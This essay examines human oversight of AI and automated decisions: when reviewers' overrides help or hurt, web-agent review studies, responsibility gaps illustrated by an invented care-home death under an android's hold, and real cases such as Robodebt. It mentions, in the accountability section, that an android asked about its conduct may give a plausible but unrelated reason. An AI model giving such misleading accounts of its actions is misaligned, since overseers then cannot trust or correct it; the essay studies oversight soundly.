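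These doctors all kept doing colonoscopies, steering the instrument and searching the bowel themselves while the tool marked suspicious spots on a screen. The city's androids do the whole job, so a nurse who only reads their reports gets no practice. Bainbridge's problem could therefore be far more serious in the city than in either country's clinics, but colonoscopy studies can't show how much more.

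### When an override makes things worse

A reviewer who overturns correct decisions adds new errors, while one who misses every error only costs her salary and gives false reassurance. In the Commission's experiment, most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whether fair or generic, than by using their own judgement. They overrode it so often that they earned no more than colleagues who had no AI.

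The AI's advantage was probably inflated, because the researchers had trained it on data from the same pool of applicants. But people overruled the fair AI partly to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred. In a care home, a worker could similarly override a fair schedule of visits to give extra time to the residents she likes.

Simple arithmetic shows when review does more good than harm. If every override of a correct decision produces a wrong one, and every override of a wrong decision fixes it, review reduces errors only when:

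share of wrong decisions caught × error rate > share of correct decisions overturned × (1 − error rate)

If a machine gets 200 of 1,000 decisions wrong, a reviewer who catches half the errors and overturns 2% of the correct decisions removes 100 errors and adds 16. If the machine improves until only 20 are wrong, the same reviewer, working just as accurately, removes 10 errors and adds about 20, leaving about 30 instead of 20.

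In the final web-agent study, people using the old display caught 13 of the agent's 24 wrong answers and rejected two of its 24 right ones. Half the agent's answers were wrong, so review helped a great deal. At the same rates, review would do more harm than good if the agent were wrong less than about 13% of the time. That threshold is imprecise because it rests on only two mistaken rejections, but any reviewer who sometimes overturns correct decisions will do more harm than good once the agent's error rate is low enough.

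Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone.

However, counting errors treats them all as equal. If an officer wrongly blocks ten requests to put a prisoner in solitary confinement and rightly blocks five, he has added errors overall, but he may still have prevented more suffering than he caused, depending on what the ten prisoners did next. The case for keeping a reviewer is therefore strongest where she can stop the machine from doing serious harm and a mistaken refusal would do little harm.

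### Where review works

The best-known evidence in favour of human review comes from a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues of child protection call workers, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need investigation. An algorithm gave each case a risk score, and the workers overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones. They did this during their ordinary work, without being told which scores to distrust.

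This counts against any claim that human review is bound to fail. Most of the newer evidence for human review concerns people and AI agents working together on a task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several such systems that performed better than agents working alone. No known trial from 2025 or 2026 found that adding a human reviewer to an AI system's decisions about people's care or liberty improved the results.

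Call workers had a clear advantage over the people in the newer experiments because they already had information that didn't come from the algorithm. They deal with the reports themselves, so a low score for an alarming case looks odd to them. The web-agent reviewers could search for the answer, and many did, but they had to look for a reason to doubt. A nurse who sees a resident every evening can check the android's report against those visits, but a remote reviewer has no such check if the notes, footage and summary all come from the android.

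Extra time helps only if the reviewer spends it on the right evidence. In the second web-agent study, people who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps recognised 39% of its wrong answers and took about seven minutes on each, while people who saw a short text with citations recognised 52% and took under five minutes. The tasks differed, which may explain part of the gap, but participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. An orderly account of how the android reached its conclusion could mislead an officer reviewing a prisoner's isolation in the same way, so he would do better to spend his 12 minutes talking to the prisoner.

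The reviewer also needs the authority to act on what she finds. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But formal authority is not enough. The professionals in the Commission's experiment were free to override the AI, but in follow-up interviews 13 of them saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If a care home's managers want fewer night-time calls to doctors, a nurse who is allowed to call one may still approve the android's advice to wait until morning.

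Green's criticism therefore applies to a rule that only requires a person somewhere in the process. It is much weaker against a rule like the one Walter proposes, which makes the owner show that the specific reviewer, with the information they are given, catches the specific machine's errors.

Reviewers can hardly improve without finding out when they were wrong. The recruiters and lenders asked for feedback on whether their decisions had been correct, and for guidance on when to override. Repetition alone doesn't seem to teach reviewers when to override. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine opinion piece by researchers, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

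Prison officers who review requests from androids get misleading feedback. An officer who rejects a request to isolate a prisoner will hear about it if the prisoner attacks someone the next day, but an officer who approves an unnecessary isolation will hear nothing. After a few years, even a conscientious officer would learn to approve requests. To correct this, the prison would have to show officers when they had approved a request wrongly, for instance by planting requests that it knows to be wrong.

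## Accountability and the responsibility gap

Suppose a mistake gets past every reviewer and someone dies. At 2.40 a.m. in one of the imagined city's care homes, a confused resident climbs out of bed, wanders into his neighbour's room and raises his walking stick. An android grips his arms and presses him against the wall. He struggles for four minutes, then stops breathing.

The manufacturer had retrained the android's model the month before. In tests, the new version stepped in sooner when residents threatened each other, and fewer residents got hurt. The home's manager had installed the update and followed the written policy, which lets an android hold a resident until the danger has passed and requires it to alert the night supervisor. The android sent the alert at once, but the supervisor opened it six minutes later. She was supervising 150 androids across two or three homes and was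 dealing with a fall in another building. The man's daughter wants to know who is responsible, but the manufacturer, the manager and the supervisor each have a good excuse.

### What accountability requires

"Accountability" often means little more than good government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, an inspector or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These range from a criminal sentence to the embarrassment of explaining oneself on television. Consequences need not follow every time, but if they were never possible, the actor would only be providing information.

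This definition rules out several things the home's owner might offer the daughter. A web page with monthly restraint figures is transparency, because nobody has to defend the figures. A residents' committee that comments on the restraint policy in advance is participation. A meeting at which the manager expresses sorrow and takes no questions doesn't qualify either.

Accountability also differs from control, blame and liability. Control is the power to direct what happens, and an owner can have complete control of a home without having to explain himself. Blame is a judgement that someone did wrong without excuse, but an inquiry can hold the manager to account and conclude that he acted well. Liability is a legal duty to pay or accept a penalty. An insurer could pay the daughter compensation without anyone telling her why her father died.

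The android itself can produce a log and could answer the daughter's questions for hours, but it can't be the actor because it can't face consequences. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) point out in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that people have a lasting aversion to losing their rank or liberty, while an engineer can add or delete an AI system's aversions at will. Taking the model out of service may be sensible, but it is closer to a product recall than a punishment. Schmitz and Bryson see no more value in saying that this holds the model responsible than in saying that swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

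A home staffed mostly by androids therefore has few people who can be actors in Bovens's sense. Of the five kinds of accountability Bovens distinguishes (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), this weakens the professional kind most. If a nurse had held the man against the wall, a disciplinary tribunal could have compared her conduct with the standards of her profession and ended her career. When an android does it, the tribunal has no nurse to examine. Courts and inspectors can still act, but they have to start with a manager or an owner who wasn't in the room.

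### The argument that nobody is to blame

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although no one meets the conditions for it. The classic argument that learning machines create such gaps comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what she did.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that knowledge and control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.
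3. A machine that learns changes its behaviour with experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Human supervision often can't make up for this, because the machine is too fast or knows more than the supervisor, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. For a growing class of harms, therefore, nobody has enough knowledge and control to be fairly held responsible.

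Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Neither case fits a learning machine, such as his example of a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. He considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he wants moral and legal ways of dealing with the responsibility gap.

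The third step fits the robot dog better than the android. The dog changes its gait while running around the flat, so nobody can test the new gait first. The android's model changed on a known date, because someone at the manufacturer decided to retrain it and the manager agreed to install the new version. Either of them could have asked how that version handles a frail man who struggles. An android that kept learning between updates would be much more like the dog, which is a reason to keep such androids out of care homes.

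Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer can at least predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, but rejects it because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. Yet we seldom require certainty before we blame someone. We blame a driver for speeding past a school even though he doesn't know whether he will hit a child, or which one. If a city's androids hold residents 200 times a day and one hold in 50,000 is fatal, the city could expect a death about every eight months. Anyone with those figures could foresee that someone would die, though not who or when, so it is fair to ask the owner to defend taking that risk. If the holds prevent more deaths than they cause, the owner may have a good defence.

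The fourth step matters most for staffing. Matthias observes in a footnote that if every machine could have a human expert in control of it, nobody would need the machine. That is a good argument against one supervisor per machine, but an owner can choose from many ratios between that and one per 150. If he hires one supervisor when ten would have noticed the struggle, the lack of control is his own doing, and he can't use it as an excuse.

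Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a more drastic conclusion from a military example. An autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. A human who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and argues that it would be unjust to hold any of them responsible. Since a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

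Sparrow's reason for this condition also applies to care. He writes that if nobody takes responsibility for the decision to kill an enemy, we treat that enemy like vermin, and that the enemy's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A care home surely owes its residents at least as much.

The rest of the argument carries over less well. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He also has in mind machines that are autonomous in the sense that they act on their own beliefs, desires and values, and he holds that nobody else can be responsible for what such an agent does. The android's aims came from its manufacturer and the home's owner, so it probably isn't autonomous in this sense. The principle is doubtful even for agents that are. A human prison officer is fully autonomous, but if he beats a prisoner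 to death, we may blame both him and the governor who left him alone on a violent wing without training.

Sparrow thinks requiring human approval for each use of lethal force would avoid the responsibility gap for a while. But he expects the pressures that led armies to buy the robots would eventually lead them to drop the requirement. Care institutions face time pressure as well as budget pressure, because an emergency hold can't wait for approval. But whoever wrote the standing order that permits the hold can be asked to defend it.

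### Whether the gap is real

Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a responsibility gap, and Peter Königs questions whether one would be much of a problem. Doubt like Königs's has some force in a care home. Residents die every winter of infections that nobody could have prevented, and their families can grieve without anyone to blame. Most residents would probably accept androids that halved the number of deaths under restraint, even if nobody could be blamed for the rest.

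Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the more often people can legitimately avoid blame, the less incentive they have to prevent the next accident. Blame doesn't affect how easily an infection spreads, but a manufacturer that knows it will always have an excuse may spend less on testing, and deaths could then rise again.

Another reply is that whoever chooses to use the machine accepts responsibility in advance. Schieman, discussing Sparrow's argument, grants that in an obvious sense people bear responsibility for what robots do if they let them loose. In Matthias's own second step, the operator accepts responsibility by switching the machine on. He thinks this no longer holds once she can't predict what the machine will do, but people often knowingly take responsibility for unpredictable things, as when they buy a large dog.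 This seems fair as long as they had a real choice and could take precautions. The home's owner had both, but the night supervisor hadn't made the choice, because 150 androids were already running when she arrived for her shift.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, separate blame from answerability, which is a duty to give reasons to the people affected. Someone who puts an AI agent to work must answer for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong and couldn't have foreseen the particular accident. This is fair because she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harm of that type.

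The owner could justify the hold to the daughter by showing that her father was about to fracture another man's skull. Or he could excuse it by saying that the policy should have limited how long a hold could last, but that nobody could reasonably have known this at the time. If he can do neither, he is open to blame. In each case the daughter gets an answer, which Matthias's argument had seemed to rule out.

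The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what reflects their own judgement. If the owner's precautions were flawless, he has no policy to reconsider and so nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues reply that by taking precautions the owner was already responding to the reasons against the harm, so he had the opportunity Shoemaker requires. A more practical reply is that nobody can tell whether the precautions were flawless until the owner has had to explain them.

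If a duty to answer never led to anything further, the answers would soon become form letters, and the duty would fall short of accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires possible consequences. Baum and colleagues also consider only one person directing one or more agents. They leave out cases in which several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge, and both are true of the city's homes. Their point that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to divide up may still apply there. On that view, the manufacturer and the user can each be fully answerable for the same harm, so neither the manufacturer nor the home could send the daughter away by pointing to the other.

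### Many hands and the nearest person

Large organisations produced harms without a clear culprit long before they had AI. So many people contribute to an organisation's actions that outsiders can't tell who did what. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. People also leave before their ideas take effect or turn out badly. According to Bovens, this leaves traditions and decisions whose originators are gone.

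In the restraint case, the people who contributed to the man's death include the engineer who chose the training examples, the tester who passed the new version, the doctor who approved the restraint policy and the finance director who set the ratio at one supervisor for 150 androids. Each can truthfully say that the man would have lived if someone else had acted differently. Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with this.

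| Strategy | Who answers | In the restraint case |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The organisation as a whole | The company answers without anyone having to trace who did what, but no individual has to change |
| Hierarchical | The person at the top, who then questions those below | The director answers to the outside world and questions the manager, but the chain ends at the android |
| Collective | Any member, for everything | The home's cook is as accountable as the finance director, which is unfair |
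| Individual | Each person, for their own contribution | This is the fairest, but the android made the most direct contribution |

Using androids also moves many of the choices that shape residents' care out of the home. Each of the city's homes has fewer than four human care staff, and many of the people who make these choices work for the manufacturer or at head office, where families never meet them. After a death, a family looking for someone to blame will find very few people in the building.

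When a robot does harm, people will probably look for someone to punish. The philosopher John Danaher calls the mismatch between this wish and the lack of anyone who deserves punishment the "retribution gap". The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* lists him among several writers who discuss the objection that military robots would leave no appropriate subject of punishment. Proof that nobody meets the conditions for blame won't make people less angry, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci credit Danaher with observing that such feelings can fuel the search for a scapegoat.

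The night supervisor is the most likely scapegoat. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person in this position has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. Under Schmitz and Bryson's test, a properly accountable person has both discretion and something to lose, and a person in a moral crumple zone has only the latter.

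The alert arrived at 2.40 and she opened it at 2.46, which makes her look bad. But even if she had received no alerts that night and had only watched the androids' cameras, for five seconds each, one round of all 150 would have taken 12.5 minutes. She would have had about a one in three chance of looking at the right camera during a four-minute hold. She could have checked every android once every four minutes only if she had been responsible for 48 or fewer. Even then, five seconds of video might not have shown that a man couldn't breathe.

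The nearest human is sometimes to blame. The supervisor would be if she had been asleep or had muted her alerts to watch a film. An inquiry can judge whether she was at fault by asking whether a competent and attentive person in her place, with the same 150 androids, would have saved him. If such a person would usually have failed too, the inquiry should turn to whoever decided how many androids she would supervise.

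### Four gaps in one death

So far the argument has mostly been about blame, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps and trace them to different causes, some of them organisational. A gap can therefore appear even if no machine learns anything.

The culpability gap is the one Matthias described, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. An investigator could establish whether the restraint case contains one. Without an investigation, a case can appear to have such a gap even when somebody is at fault. If the manufacturer counted only the injuries that its new version prevented, and never tested what a long hold does to a frail man, somebody left out an obvious test.

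A gap in moral accountability arises when people can't explain their own conduct to each other. For example, a doctor who relies on an AI system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. The manager can explain why he installed the update, but not why the android kept pressing for four minutes. If he asks the android, it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what it did. Engineers could learn more by running the same scene many times in simulation with the old and new versions of the model. If the old version usually let go after 40 seconds and the new one didn't, the daughter would learn that the retraining probably made the difference, even if nobody could explain how the model works internally.

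Public accountability is the duty of public agencies to explain themselves to a public forum. A gap opens when discretion moves to technical experts, often in private companies, whom the public can't easily question. In an ordinary care home, a nurse would judge at the bedside how much resistance counts as danger, and an inspector could ask her about it. In a home staffed mostly by AI, an engineer may have settled this for every home in the city through her choice of training examples, and she may never have met an inspector. The gap would remain even if the home's manager were excellent at his job.

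The gap in active responsibility comes before the harm, when the people who design or use a system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to do so. The manager saw that injuries between residents were falling and didn't ask how the androids were achieving this. The manufacturer assumed that the home would report rough handling, and the home assumed that the manufacturer had tested for it. For residents, this is the most important of the four gaps to close, because only closing this one could have saved this man.

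Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that the four gaps are connected, and a remedy for one can make another worse. After the death, the owner might write a 60-page restraint policy so that investigators can always tell who broke a rule. That would narrow the culpability gap, but a manager who is safe from blame as long as he follows the policy has less reason to go and see how residents react when an android comes near them. Changing only the legal rules has a similar weakness, since a company can pay for each death and leave its androids unchanged.

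### Officials as the only moral agents

Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI doesn't have to create responsibility gaps in public institutions, and that when gaps appear, someone has designed the technology or the institution badly. They think modern AI is more than a tool, because it can act on its own and serve many purposes, but they deny that it could be a moral agent. To them, it belongs with the procedures, records and chains of command that already shape what officials do but can't be blamed for it. They describe AI as the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of an institution whose only moral agents are humans, who answer through a chain of superiors to elected politicians.

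The mistake to avoid is creating an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap hidden by the false belief that the machine is responsible. If the home announced that the android had made an error and was no longer in service, the daughter might think the responsible party had been dealt with, even though no human had answered for anything.

The proposal also clarifies how far "I followed the policy" excuses a manager. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a good official carries out orders as if he agreed with them. The official gives up some of his own judgement and in return carries little blame as long as he keeps to the rules. This bargain is acceptable only if somebody answers for the rules. The excuse may therefore clear the manager, but the inquiry should then turn to whoever wrote or approved the policy. In a state prison, the chain of responsibility leads to a minister.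 A private care home has no such chain, so an inspector or a court would have to do more to hold those behind the policy to account.

Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions for the use of AI. Lines of human accountability must be clear and just, humans must be able to verify that the system works correctly, and the AI must not weaken the institution's faithful application of the law or its long-term capacity to serve the public.

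Even at 150 androids per supervisor, the owner can easily meet the first condition on paper by putting the supervisor's name next to each android. But the line of responsibility also has to be just, and the supervisor didn't have enough discretion for that. She couldn't hire a colleague or rewrite the restraint policy, and if she had switched the androids off, hundreds of residents would have had nobody to help them.

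The second condition is harder to meet. Schmitz and Bryson argue that people can check an AI system's results without understanding its inner workings. If a system marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both and check it. This works for a letter about someone's benefits, which can wait until the official has read it, but not for a restraint, which can't wait. By the time anyone could have checked this one, the man was dead. Decisions that can wait are also a problem at this ratio, since by the earlier estimate one person can properly review the decisions of only about 40 androids. Schmitz and Bryson also hold that it is illegitimate to credit or blame people for results they can't verify to some preset level of certainty. By that standard, the supervisor can't answer for these androids.

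Someone higher up can oversee the androids by checking the system as a whole instead of each act. The city's androids carry out 200 holds a day, or about 6,000 a month. If 3% are dangerously forceful, a reviewer who watches 100 randomly chosen recordings has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only one in 1,000 is, her chance drops to about 10%, and she would need to watch roughly 2,400 recordings to raise it to 95%. At five minutes each, that takes 200 hours a month, or a little more than one full-time job for the whole city. These figures assume that she recognises every dangerous hold she sees, which is optimistic because reviewers often miss errors. Even if the checks cost several times as much, the director of a company with thousands of androids could hardly claim that it couldn't afford them.

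The proposal can therefore work at 150 androids per supervisor, but only if the person accountable for the use of restraint is the one who approved the policy, chose the ratio and had the money for checks. If the owner makes the night supervisor accountable instead, the supervisor becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

Even with the right person named, the third condition may fail. Schmitz and Bryson warn that AI can make an institution less resilient unless it keeps enough employees to cope with a crisis and preserve institutional knowledge. In the hour after the death, someone has to secure the recordings, phone the daughter and look after the neighbour who saw it, while the other 149 androids still need a supervisor. Someone also has to decide whether to suspend all holds in the city's other homes, where the androids on duty use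 the same retrained model. Suspending holds could leave residents unprotected from each other, but waiting until morning could lead to a second death. The only person awake who knows about the problem may be a supervisor without the authority to decide.

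## Who answered when automated decisions went wrong

The death in the care home is invented, but real people have lost income or care, and in one case were detained for a few minutes, because institutions relied on faulty automated decisions. Five such cases from Australia, the Netherlands and the United States show who had to answer afterwards. None involved an AI agent. The largest used simple division, and most of the others used fixed rules or a score. They are therefore better evidence about institutions than about advanced AI. That makes them useful here, because the city's owner can buy better androids but will still have managers, budgets and lawyers much like those in the five cases.

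### Robodebt in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to decide whether people had been overpaid benefits and to bill them for the difference. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the scheme as "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal".

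The error came from averaging income. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only employers' totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefit offices, spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year, claims benefits and correctly declares no income. She then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half and claims nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. Unless people in her position could prove otherwise, the department sent them a bill with a 10% penalty added.

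Before Robodebt, officers used the same tax data only to pick out about 20,000 suspicious files a year. They checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt removed the officers from most cases and left people to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

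From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. Only about 40% of people had made contact during the pilots, so officials could have expected most recipients to end up with an averaged debt by default. By late January 2017 the department had raised such debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that the scheme was linked to suicides.

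Officials had known about the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefit policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A February 2015 briefing to ministers mentioned that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change.

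More warnings came once the letters went out, and by the end of 2016 newspapers were reporting many false debts. In January 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of her department, that Campbell was being "misled" about averaging. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten* recounts that nobody listened and that Taylor resigned that July. According to InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022), a tax office director emailed the department in 2017 to demand that it "cease and desist" using the data until it could give assurances, but the department refused.

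The bodies meant to catch such errors did little better. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, had doubts about the legality of averaging, but officials gave him a false explanation. His April 2017 report said the scheme raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers then cited it to critics as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Some members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging income alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected the debts of people who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. Few outsiders noticed, because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level rulings. In August 2018, a law firm's draft advice also concluded that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised the advice or acted on it.

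The scheme lasted another 15 months. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as nil, hoping to end the case. The government conceded a second case, Amato, that November, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt.

### Who paid for Robodebt

The government agreed in 2020 to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.75 billion in debts. A first class-action settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever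 class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Much of this was refunds of people's own money and cancellation of debts the government had no proper basis for claiming, rather than compensation. The two settlements total A$587 million. If the newer one goes to about 125,000 people, the number in AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the average payment will be A$3,800. Those who asked for an individual assessment of their losses must wait until at least mid-2028, almost 12 years after the mass letters began.

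The consequences for individuals were much smaller. Independent reviewers for the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Only the four who still worked there were sanctioned, with penalties from a reprimand to a demotion, according to the APSC's *Executive summary*. Campbell and another former department head, Renée Leon, committed 25 of the breaches. ACOSS, the main body for Australian welfare charities, noted that the commissioner could not punish either of them because they had left. They must still disclose the findings if they apply for government work. The government had already stood Campbell down without pay from a later post after the Royal Commission reported.

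Corruption findings took even longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), including Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal as minister and later became prime minister. In 2024 the NACC declined to investigate. It thought significant new evidence was unlikely and noted that it couldn't impose sanctions, as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports. It opened an investigation in April 2025, and in March 2026 it announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC 2026). It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

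Neither will go on trial as a result. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says that key admissions made during the investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings, and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The investigation did produce new evidence, contrary to what the NACC had expected in 2024, but none that a prosecutor could use. The daughter in the restraint case could face a similar trade-off. An inquiry that prevents witnesses' statements from being used against them may tell her much more about her father's death, but make it harder to convict anyone.

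The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading. The Royal Commission had been harsher on Campbell, concluding that she knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, according to InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023). These findings can be consistent, because corruption is a narrower charge than a breach of the code. But the outcome would frustrate anyone who had hoped a chain of command would lead to someone who answered for the whole scheme. The minister could say his officials had misled him, and most of the officials had left.

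Some of those who objected say they suffered for it. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports on a lawsuit by another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, who alleges that the agency mistreated her after she raised concerns and took part in the Royal Commission. No court has yet ruled on her claims.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

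The Dutch tax office paid childcare benefit in advance, then checked claims and decided which parents had to repay it. A parent who made a small mistake, such as not paying all of the family's own contribution, could have to repay a full year's benefit, which for many families meant tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a statistical model also gave claims a risk score, and lacking Dutch nationality raised the score.

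The model discriminated, but most of the harm to families came from the all-or-nothing rule and from officials who treated parents as fraudsters on thin evidence. Many victims came under suspicion because the office was investigating their childminding agency, whatever score the model had given them.

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system had officials examine the highest-scoring claims by hand, but Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that they could not see why a claim had scored highly. Parents could go to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. By then some families had been in trouble for more than a decade.

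In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in a memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow her advice. The national ombudsman also criticised the office that year, so in this case a formal reviewer found the fault fairly early, but he couldn't force the office to change. The case became a national scandal only after a parents' lawyer, two persistent members of parliament and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL pursued it.

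The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, and tens of thousands qualified. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but this moved public money from one part of the state to another. Politicians faced heavier consequences than in Australia. The junior finance minister resigned in December 2019, as did the whole government in January 2021 after a damning parliamentary inquiry. However, Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister, his party came first in the election two months later, and he led the next government too. Prosecutors decided not to prosecute the tax office or its officials.

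### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for aides who help disabled people on low incomes to wash, eat and get out of bed at home. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and recommended a number of hours. The state then introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours of help a week, which the algorithm cut to 32.

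Some of the cuts followed from the algorithm's design, but others were mistakes. According to a 2018 investigation by the technology news site The Verge, the software did not account properly for cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, and the supplier had also mishandled diabetes. Even when the code worked, the questionnaire could produce misleading data. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, described an assessor who recorded that a man had no foot problems because he had no feet.

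The nurses still visited and asked the questions, but they no longer served as a check on the decision. They could see how much help a person needed but could not change the hours, so people who objected were told that the computer had decided.

The harm lasted more than two years. The plaintiffs told the courts that they had missed meals, gone without baths and sat in soiled clothes. Legal Aid uncovered the faults because its clients kept calling about lost hours, and it had to go to court to learn how the algorithm worked. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in the clients' favour, and in May 2018 a judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm. The clients won because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change, so a state that had announced the same bad algorithm correctly might have kept it.

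People had already missed baths and meals by the time the court issued its order. Arkansas replaced the system, and no official is known to have lost a job over it.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Older Americans often need weeks in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after a hospital stay. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. A lawsuit that began in November 2023 accuses UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer, of using these predictions to stop paying too early. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

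UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. Much of the case depends on whether staff could depart from its predictions. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could give one patient an extra week, but only by cutting other stays short.

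The lawsuit's best-known claim, that the tool has a 90% error rate, is misleading. According to the complaint, about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably well below 90%.

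Even a much lower error rate would be serious. In 2023 private Medicare plans, the kind Lokken had, denied 3.2 million requests to approve care of all kinds. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. If only a tenth of the denials that nobody appealed were also wrong, about 280,000 more requests were wrongly denied. These figures cover every private Medicare insurer and include decisions made without any algorithm. The 12% appeal rate also casts some doubt on the complaint's figure of 0.2%, though patients leaving hospital may appeal far less often than others because they are old, ill and in a hurry.

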